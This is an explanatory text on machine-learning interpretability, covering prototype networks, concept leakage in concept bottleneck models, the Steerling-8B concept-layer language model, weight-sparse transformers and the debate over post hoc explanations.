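In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype head of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.4 to a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would contribute 10.9 to the woodpecker's score, which is again the exact sum of its contributions.

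A prototype starts as a list of numbers that can't be viewed as an image. Training moves each image's patch vectors closer to the prototypes of its own species and away from those of other species, then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species. This lets the model display a real piece of a photograph for each prototype. A final stage adjusts the voting weights and shrinks most of those that count against a species, so the model rarely identifies a bird by the prototypes it doesn't resemble.

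Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks. On cropped bird photographs, it ranged from 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version of the same network to 3.5 points less accurate. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best models of the time, but the full explanation then includes 30 prototypes per species.

### Concept leakage

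Training a unit to predict a concept doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. Suppose joint training gives the red body unit a value of 0.9 for tanagers and 0.7 for cardinals. Both values count as "yes", so the unit's concept accuracy is perfect. But $f$ can distinguish the two species from this unit alone, by checking whether its value is above 0.8. If a user sees that a cardinal is clearly red and changes 0.7 to 1, this correct edit pushes the model towards predicting a tanager.

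This is concept leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines its amount as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird is red leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species. Knowing the unit's value as well leaves none, so the unit leaks one bit.

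Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how this could happen in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Joint training rewards the model for encoding any clue about spread in the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that clue too.

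Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed the problem on the knee x-rays by training bottleneck models with only one concept, which should make accurate grading impossible. With only the tenth concept, a model given its true value had an error of 0.80. The sequential and independent models did about as badly (0.75 and 0.79), but the joint model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42). To grade that well, the joint model must have relied mostly on information that its concept unit carried but the unit's label didn't describe.

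Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that each predicted the concepts and the final answer with about 99% accuracy. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model lost no accuracy, while the other scored 30 percentage points below what a final layer trained on true concepts could achieve.

They also propose a leakage score, which measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. Across eight datasets, performance fell more in models with higher scores when true concepts replaced predicted ones, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. But a model can score low without having a good bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the score for four designs, training each once. An energy-based model scored 0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, but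 only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

### What the concept units respond to

Leakage concerns a concept unit's output. Margeloiu and colleagues also examined the unit's input, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a unit. One of their methods, integrated gradients, adds up a unit's gradients as the image changes gradually from a baseline to the real photograph.

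The unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour didn't respond to the leg. This happened in both the independent and joint models. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input.

This conclusion depends on post hoc methods, so anyone who rejects post hoc explanations as unreliable would have trouble using it against built-in concepts. The researchers themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models. Their one-concept test avoids this weakness because it only compares errors.

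The training labels may provide a less dramatic explanation. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird data by majority vote, giving all birds of a species the same concept labels. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even in a photograph that hides the wings. A network can then predict leg colour by recognising the species from the whole bird, and nothing in its training requires it to use the leg. If so, the saliency maps were right and the labels were at fault. Users would still be misled, since they would naturally take "yellow legs" to mean that the model had detected yellow legs.

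### Patches that look alike only to the network

A ProtoPNet explanation makes sense to a viewer only if patches with similar vectors also look similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, and whether patches that look similar have similar vectors.

They first looked for patches that look different to people but are close together in the network's space. They took photographs that the model classified correctly and changed some pixels by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The model still predicted the right species, but in one example it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had in the original photograph.

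Somebody has to design such noise, and most deep networks are vulnerable to it. The test in the other direction is more worrying because the problem it revealed could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the images of half the species as low-quality JPEGs and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. When they gave the models uncompressed test images of those species, similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions look much the same to a person.

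The compression had become a clue to the species, but the explanation did not reveal this. It showed two patches of feathers side by side, so a viewer would assume the feathers were what matched. The same thing could happen with medical scans if one hospital's machine leaves faint marks and that hospital treats most of the severe cases.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the models more robust but less accurate. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, addressed the ambiguity by illustrating each prototype with several patches. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but show different parts of the bird, the viewer can infer that the prototype is about colour. The resulting models were about as accurate as the original networks. Showing several patches helps with features that people can see, but viewers would be no more likely to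 notice compression in several patches than in one. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) applies a further method to a trained ProtoPNet to explain its prototypes, so a model designed to be interpretable also needs a post hoc explanation.

### Blocking the leak or redirecting it

The simplest fix for concept leakage is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches $f$. The values 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the hidden difference between the species disappears. Parisini and colleagues point out that when $f$ and $g$ are also trained independently, leakage is impossible by construction. However, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that rounding makes predictions less accurate. Another option is to raise $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduced leakage but never eliminated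 it, and that values above about 10 tended to make the answers worse or increase leakage.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the flaw is in the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty. For yes/no concepts, the loss becomes, in simplified form,

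$$L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the value of unit $j$, and its target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the bird example, this would pull the red body unit towards 3 for cardinals and tanagers alike. The method also adds random noise to the units, which blurs any small differences that remain. Almudévar and colleagues report that this creates a true bottleneck and makes corrections work better than existing alternatives do.

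These repairs cannot supply information that the concepts lack. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper recommends allowing leakage but keeping it out of the values that users edit. Its method calculates the ordinary loss on the answer a second time, with every concept set to its true value, and gives this second loss a large weight. This trains the model to give good answers both before and after a correction.

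He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the concepts. A leak-free model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabeled units, trained with the extra term, identified 73.3%, and its answers improved when it received true concept values. Large models of this type trained without the extra term had hardly responded to corrections. The leak-free and leaky models predicted the concepts with almost the same accuracy.

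The method fixes the problem with corrections, but it doesn't make the answer fully readable. The score for each species is still an exact sum, but 500 of its terms have no name. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't explain the answer fully either, and is less accurate. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average more than four of the five were for the same concepts. This is reassuring about how the model uses its concepts, but less so about how much they contribute in total, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

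### A bottleneck fitted to a finished network

In 2023, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published the post hoc concept bottleneck, a design that doesn't fit neatly into either category. It starts with a network already trained without concepts and leaves its weights unchanged.

For each concept, a researcher trains a linear probe on the network's activations, and the probe's weights give a direction $v_i$ for the concept. The concept's value for a new image with activation $a(x)$ is its position along that direction:

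$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{a(x) \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

The researcher then replaces the network's final layer with a new linear layer trained on these values alone. The resulting model works like the one in the bird example. Each answer is an exact sum of concept contributions, and a user can edit a concept and see how the answer changes.

The new model is intrinsically interpretable by the test that Gao and colleagues use, because it computes its answer from the concepts. But its explanations describe the new model, and the original network may have reached the same answer in another way. The concepts also depend on what linear classifiers can find in a network that was never trained on them, which was a disadvantage in the comparison by Koh and colleagues. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the published accuracies still tend to be lower than those of opaque networks. One version makes up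 for this by also giving the final layer the original activations, but the answer can then depend on information that has no concept label.

Leakage is possible even without that route. If a layer has 512 units and the researcher uses 512 concepts with independent directions, the concept values contain all the information in the activations. The new final layer could then reproduce the original one exactly, even if the directions were random and the concept names meant nothing. A researcher can check for this by fitting the same bottleneck with random directions and comparing the accuracy.

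## Language models trained to be interpretable

The bird classifiers in the previous section needed labels for 112 concepts. A language model needs many more because text covers a wider range of subjects, and a trillion tokens of training text is too much to label by hand. The company Guide Labs used other language models to do the labelling. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and a concept layer with over 33,000 named concepts just before its output.

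### Labelling the training text

Madsen and colleagues call their labelling system Atlas. It works in three stages.

1. **Tags.** Atlas cuts a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each with roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). A language model then attaches short tags to each chunk. A passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon got "video-games", "random-generation" and "how-to", among others.
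2. **Concepts.** This produces 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorts them into 80,000 groups, and a language model discards about 17,000 incoherent ones, then gives each of the rest a name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates leaves 33,732 concepts.
3. **Labels.** A smaller network learns from 2.3 million labelled chunks to predict which concepts a chunk contains. It then labels the full training text, about 11 billion chunks.

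A language model rated the results from 1 to 5, where 2 means a concept is at least minimally present. The concepts from the second stage averaged 3.50 on their chunks, but the smaller network's labels averaged 2.94 on text it hadn't seen. Steerling-8B therefore learned its concepts from labels that were often only loosely related to the text.

### How the output score splits

In an ordinary language model, the last transformer layer produces an activation $h$, and the output layer gives each possible token $y$ the score $h \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is that token's list of weights. Steerling-8B's concept layer sits between the two and splits $h$ into three parts:

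$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The number $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the activity of named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a direction that the model learns for that concept. The second sum has the same form but covers about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave out. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score is also a sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

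Suppose $h$ is (4, 2), the weights for the token "salt" are (1, 2), and one named concept, "seasoning food", is active at 0.5 with the direction (4, 0).

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "salt" |
|---|---|---|
| "Seasoning food" | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Unnamed concepts | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Residual | (1, 1) | 3 |
| **Total** | **(4, 2)** | **8** |

If a user switches "seasoning food" off and leaves the other parts alone, the score falls by exactly 2.

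Like the sums in the bird example, this split is exact, but that guarantees less than it seems to, because the residual is defined as whatever the other parts leave out. The parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept directions were random. Unless someone edits a concept, the output layer receives the same vector as it would without a concept layer. A researcher could also get an exact split from any finished language model by running a sparse autoencoder on its last layer and keeping the reconstruction error as a third term.

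What sets Steerling-8B apart is its training, which pushes the concepts to be meaningful and the residual to be small. Atlas labels whole chunks, so the loss for named concepts asks only that a concept be active somewhere in the chunk. In simplified form, the model's estimate that concept $c$ is present is

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activity at token $t$. If it is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the estimate for the chunk is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3$, or 0.78.

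A second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the correct named concepts, and a third penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. The researchers also set parts of the residual to zero at random, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit concept leakage, they often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the Atlas labels during training.

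### Making a missing word meaningful

Steerling-8B also has a way to estimate which tokens in a prompt mattered. The obvious test is to remove a token and measure the change in the score:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score of output $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. But a network needs some input at every position, so removing a token means replacing it with something else. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, which an ordinary language model never sees in training, the score may change because the input is unfamiliar and not because the token is missing.

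Most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after a mask token has replaced a random share of the words. It fills in blocks of 64 tokens, one block after another, but in any order within a block. Because it was trained on masked text, masking "not" in "the film was not good" gives it a kind of input it was trained to handle, and the change in its predictions is a reasonable measure of what "not" contributed.

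In practice, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, as in the saliency maps of the previous section, with the mask as the baseline. They say the model saw the states along the path from the mask to the real word during training. This seems too generous, because training replaces words with masks and never gives the model a vector between the two. Masking the word and running the model again would avoid the problem.

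The company also advertises a third kind of explanation, which traces an output to training data. It uses a similarity search to find the training chunks that most resemble the output. The researchers say this doesn't show which chunks caused the output.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models whose explanations meet five conditions.

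| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The concepts feed the output layer |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit, within a stated tolerance | The score is a sum of contributions |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the edited state | The model trains on masked text |
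| Interpretation | Each variable's description matches what it encodes | The concepts learn from Atlas labels |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Training shrinks the residual, which stays visible as a separate term |

The definition is relative to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of edits. The researchers say they are not making a claim about every neuron or attention head.

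As the arithmetic above shows, a model could satisfy agreement even if its concepts meant nothing. The case for Steerling-8B therefore depends mostly on interpretation and coverage. Both have to be measured, because the design can encourage them but can't guarantee them.

### How much the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding the absolute values of the three contributions to a score and calculating the share that comes from concepts. In the "salt" example, this is (2 + 3)/8, or 0.625. For Steerling-8B, the average is 0.876, so the residual accounts for about 12%. Removing the residual would raise coverage to 1, but in a small-scale test this reduced capability so much that the researchers kept the residual.

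The measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so 0.876 is only an upper limit on the share that comes from named concepts, and the true share could be much lower. The losses don't keep the unnamed part small, because it is meant to reproduce everything the labels miss.

Ignoring signs can also overstate how much the concepts contribute to the final score. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.9, even though the named and unnamed contributions mostly cancel and the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

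### Whether the names fit

The researchers tested the concept names on people. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ with the highest lift,

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

which measures how much more common a word is in chunks with that label than in text generally. If "yeast" is one word in 1,000 in chunks about baking and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

Nine people saw such lists for a sample of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They suggested names for the concepts and rated how clearly the words in each list pointed to a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from.

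| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 |

The Atlas names did well, although the study covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the list. A larger limitation is that the words came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B. The ratings would have been the same if the model did not use its concepts at all, so the study supports the labels but doesn't show that the model's concept units match them.

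A separate measurement does involve the model: for each concept in a random sample, the researchers found the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. A language model then rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. This result is more encouraging because no loss directly trains the model to produce the match, but it still depends on a language model's judgement.

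Steering is a harder test, in which a concept's direction is added to the model's activations. If the direction represents the concept it is named for, the model should then write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues steered a late checkpoint from the main training run with 72 random concepts, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
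| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering brought in the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The researchers attribute these problems to the training, which had never included such edits, so the steered state was as different from the states that occurred in training as a vector of zeros would be in an ordinary model. By their own standard, such edits failed the validity condition, so the researchers added a steering phase to a later stage of training.

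### The cost in capability

To find out what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They then fitted a curve to the best loss $L$ that each type reached with an amount of computation $C$:

$$L = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means the loss falls faster as computation grows. Adding the concept layer changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. The researchers call this a small, fixed offset for each type of model, and they conclude that the performance penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

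The steeper slopes are exaggerated, as the researchers acknowledge, because the list of concepts was the same length at every model size. The concept layer took up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models at a severe disadvantage, which faded as model size increased. The slopes therefore don't show that concepts help large models learn faster.

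Estimates of the lowest loss each type of model could ever reach are uncertain. For next-token models, the fitted values are 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. Taken literally, this means that the concept layer would eventually make models much better. The second estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. The experiments are decent evidence that the performance penalty from adding concepts doesn't grow rapidly with model size, but they can't determine the exact penalty for large models. Steerling-8B's own loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models.

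This comparison also leaves out the effect of using a diffusion model, which Guide Labs chose partly for interpretability. That choice caused trouble during training, when the researchers gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%. Once the share passed about half, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, began to fall, eventually dropping about a quarter below its peak. The model scored 29.8% at the end of the main run, compared with about 25% for guessing. A short further run with more varied masking and better data raised the score to 41.6%, while the same data with heavy masking gave 28.0%.

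After this and other repairs, the researchers report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs' February release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), made a similar claim about models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. These comparisons suggest that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but they can't show how much the layer lowers performance, because the other models also differ in their data and training methods. Steerling-8B would probably have improved with more computation.

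### Outside checks

Guide Labs is reporting on its own product. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, a platform that runs on a version of Steerling-8B (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). Independent tests of the model are hard to find. One public reaction, a short forum post by simulus (*simulus shortform*), is sceptical but reports no experiment.

The post compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer. It objects that training the concept layer to match labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. They do have some effect, because each named concept contributes to the score, and changing the concept changes the score. But the named concepts could still contribute too little to decide most answers, leaving the unnamed concepts and the residual to decide them. An outside researcher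 could test this by removing the unnamed concepts and the residual and measuring how well the model predicts text with the named concepts alone.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself simple enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily mix many unrelated signals, and a person can follow each connection.

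After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The researchers also limit how many activations can be nonzero, usually to one in four.

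They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average activation. These parts and the connections between them are called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Freezing only the parts in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

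One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has just nine connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

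Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence for the researchers' explanation of the circuit, for the same reason that the misleading line-break text was good evidence in the earlier study of Claude.

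Sparse models add far more computation than a concept layer does. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't save them much work. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but not close it, and that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

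In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But the researchers have not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

The researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", simple maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line should end in a colon. They describe both results as preliminary.

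Later work looks at single weights. A weight can be easy to understand in one circuit and do something different in another, so a description that fits one task may not hold in general. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and the ordinary model Pythia-70m. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in the ordinary ones.

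### Other designs

Gao and colleagues (a different team from the OpenAI one) sort intrinsic methods by five principles in their survey. Steerling-8B follows concept alignment, though its unnamed part makes it a hybrid that sacrifices some transparency for capability. The OpenAI models fit latent sparsity, which means training an otherwise standard network to use few of its connections or units. A third group uses operations that people can inspect directly, such as Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build their output from curves that each depend on a single number. A fourth group separates information into distinct parts. For example, the Backpack language model gives every word several fixed vectors for its different senses and predicts from a weighted sum of them. The last group divides the network into modules and selects which ones process each input, as mixture-of-experts models do.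 Gao and colleagues associate each principle with some drawback, such as lower expressive power, extra labelling or more difficult training.

### What remains opaque

Steerling-8B's concept layer holds about 4% of its weights, and most of the rest are in the transformer beneath it. Suppose the model writes "guilty" and the explanation attributes the word to the concept "criminal trials", with an activity of 0.9. As with the black wings value in the bird example, the explanation doesn't show why the activity was 0.9. Masking words can show which parts of the prompt mattered, but not how the model combined them. If the model detected a contradiction between two witnesses' statements, it did so before the concept layer.

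The explanations are also limited in form. A concept's contribution to a token's score is its activity multiplied by $K_i \cdot W_y$, and $K_i \cdot W_y$ is the same in every sentence. Each concept therefore promotes or suppresses a fixed list of words, and its activity only sets how strongly. Such a list can express "this text is about trials", but not "the second witness contradicts the first". Steering adds its direction to the layers beneath the concept layer, so its effects depend on the part of the model that nobody can interpret.

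In the sparse transformers, people can follow a computation from the input to the output, but so far only for a few simple tasks. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. To find the circuits, they had to search the trained model using examples of each task. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have traced that circuit without such examples. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples.

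Many units in the more complex circuits still have several functions. Some also encode information in how strongly they activate, so describing what activates them doesn't fully explain them. Freezing the unused parts of a model at their averages is a weaker test than giving them the varied values they take on real text, and many of the circuits would probably fail that stricter test.

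## The argument that explanations made after training are inferior

Even models built to be interpretable need some analysis after training, for instance to understand the layers beneath a concept layer. Critics of post hoc methods object to relying on them when a better alternative exists. Their case rests on four claims:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.
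2. Interpretable models can usually match opaque ones, so there is little reason to put up with wrong explanations.
3. Ordinary training does nothing to make a network's variables readable, so a method applied later has no guarantee of finding readable ones.
4. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

### Explanations that imitate the model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known version of the argument. Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that reproduces most of the first model's outputs. If it reproduced all of them, nobody would need the first model. Otherwise, the second model is wrong for some inputs (one in ten if the models agree 90% of the time), and people who receive an explanation can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

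An imitation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses age and criminal history but not race. If so, the journalists' model reproduced the scores by relying on an input that COMPAS doesn't use.

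This is a strong argument against imitations, but someone interpreting a network's internals can make a much narrower claim. In the toy spam filter, unit 2 contributes 3 points to email A's score, and setting the unit to zero confirms this. The statement is partial because it leaves out unit 1 and every other email, but it would be false only if someone offered it as the whole explanation.

A complete explanation can also be simpler than the model. Suppose a network with a million weights has been trained to output whether its input contains more ones than zeros. That description takes one sentence and is correct for every input. Rudin allows for such cases, but she would say that the original model was interpretable all along. She may be right, but nobody could have known that without analysing the trained network.

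COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. The journalists had to imitate it without seeing the model, whereas a researcher who has a network's weights can examine the network directly.

An explanation can leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A viewer can see which pixels affected the network, but not why it scored one label higher than the other.

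### Where interpretable models are as accurate

Rudin's other main claim is that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

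- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone of any age with more than three.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

Credit scoring gave a similar result. The organisers of a 2018 FICO competition told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and fix mistakes in the data, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset can't measure.

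She suggests why good interpretable models might be common. Data are finite, so many different models may come close to the best achievable accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

That seems plausible for predicting arrests, which depend on many things that no questionnaire records, so complicated and simple models may reach the same limit on accuracy. Language modeling shows less sign of such a limit, since the loss of Guide Labs' models kept falling as computing power grew.

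For images, Rudin cites the prototype networks she helped design and says they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. Her claim is fair for the bird photographs, although viewers can misunderstand why two patches match.

Rudin wrote before large language models were in wide use, and her evidence doesn't cover them. Steerling-8B and OpenAI's sparse transformers are both far less capable than the strongest language models. So the claim that interpretable models perform as well as black boxes holds for many tabular datasets, roughly holds for some image tasks, and remains unproven for language.

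### No guarantee of readable variables

In a more recent argument from Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues say that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so any structure that an explanation needs will be in the model only by luck. This argument doesn't require post hoc explanations to be wrong.

A gradient, for example, describes only the effect of tiny changes, but a user usually wants to know what would happen if a word were missing or a debt were much smaller. The gradient can be used to predict this only if the model is nearly linear over the whole change. Ordinary training doesn't encourage such linearity, and the user may have no way to check for it.

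Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this worry into theorems about explanations of single predictions. They start with a family of functions that the model might belong to. Learning its prediction for one person rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the functions that remain are less complex as a group:

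$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains the functions that give the same prediction, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains those that also give the same explanation. Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

If the family includes all differentiable functions, gradients are not informative. Suppose an applicant's loan score is 0.70, and the gradient is −0.10 for each extra \$1,000 of debt. If the gradient stayed constant, the score with \$2,000 more debt would be 0.50. But a differentiable function can bend sharply after one more dollar of debt, so the true score could be almost anything.

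The gradient becomes useful if the developer also guarantees that the function bends slowly. If its slope changes by at most $L$ for each extra \$1,000, then

$$\left| f(x) - f(x_0) - f'(x_0)(x - x_0) \right| \le \frac{L}{2}(x - x_0)^2$$

where $x_0$ is the applicant's present debt and $x$ is the new one, both in thousands of dollars. With $L = 0.02$, the score at \$2,000 more debt must be within 0.04 of 0.50.

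Other popular methods behave similarly. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Günther and colleagues also show that a developer can make an explanation informative by certifying that it holds throughout a region around the applicant.

These results matter less for a researcher who has the network than for a person who receives one explanation of one decision and can't examine the model. The researcher can run thousands of inputs, record the activations and edit them. Günther and colleagues limit their claims to local explanations of models for tabular data and treat the analysis of a network's internal mechanisms as a separate field.

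Researchers can also find evidence for an explanation after training, even if nothing guaranteed beforehand that they would. Nothing in the training of Claude 3.5 Haiku guaranteed that researchers would find a readable count of the characters in a line, but they found one and used it to predict which text would disrupt the model's line breaks.

Madsen and colleagues anticipate this reply in their 2024 position paper, arguing that without guarantees nobody can know when a faithful post hoc method has been found. This is a good objection to trusting a method on every network, but a researcher studying one network can test the particular claim made about it. The drawback is that each finding needs its own tests, and a search may turn up nothing.

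### Several explanations for one network

Tests are less useful if incompatible explanations all pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could also match the network under intervention, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

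The same activations can fit two interpretations of a circuit. For example, a hidden unit might be high only when two earlier units, A and B, are both high. If high means "true", the unit computes "A and B". If high means "false", the unit computes "A or B", because it is false only when A and B are both false.

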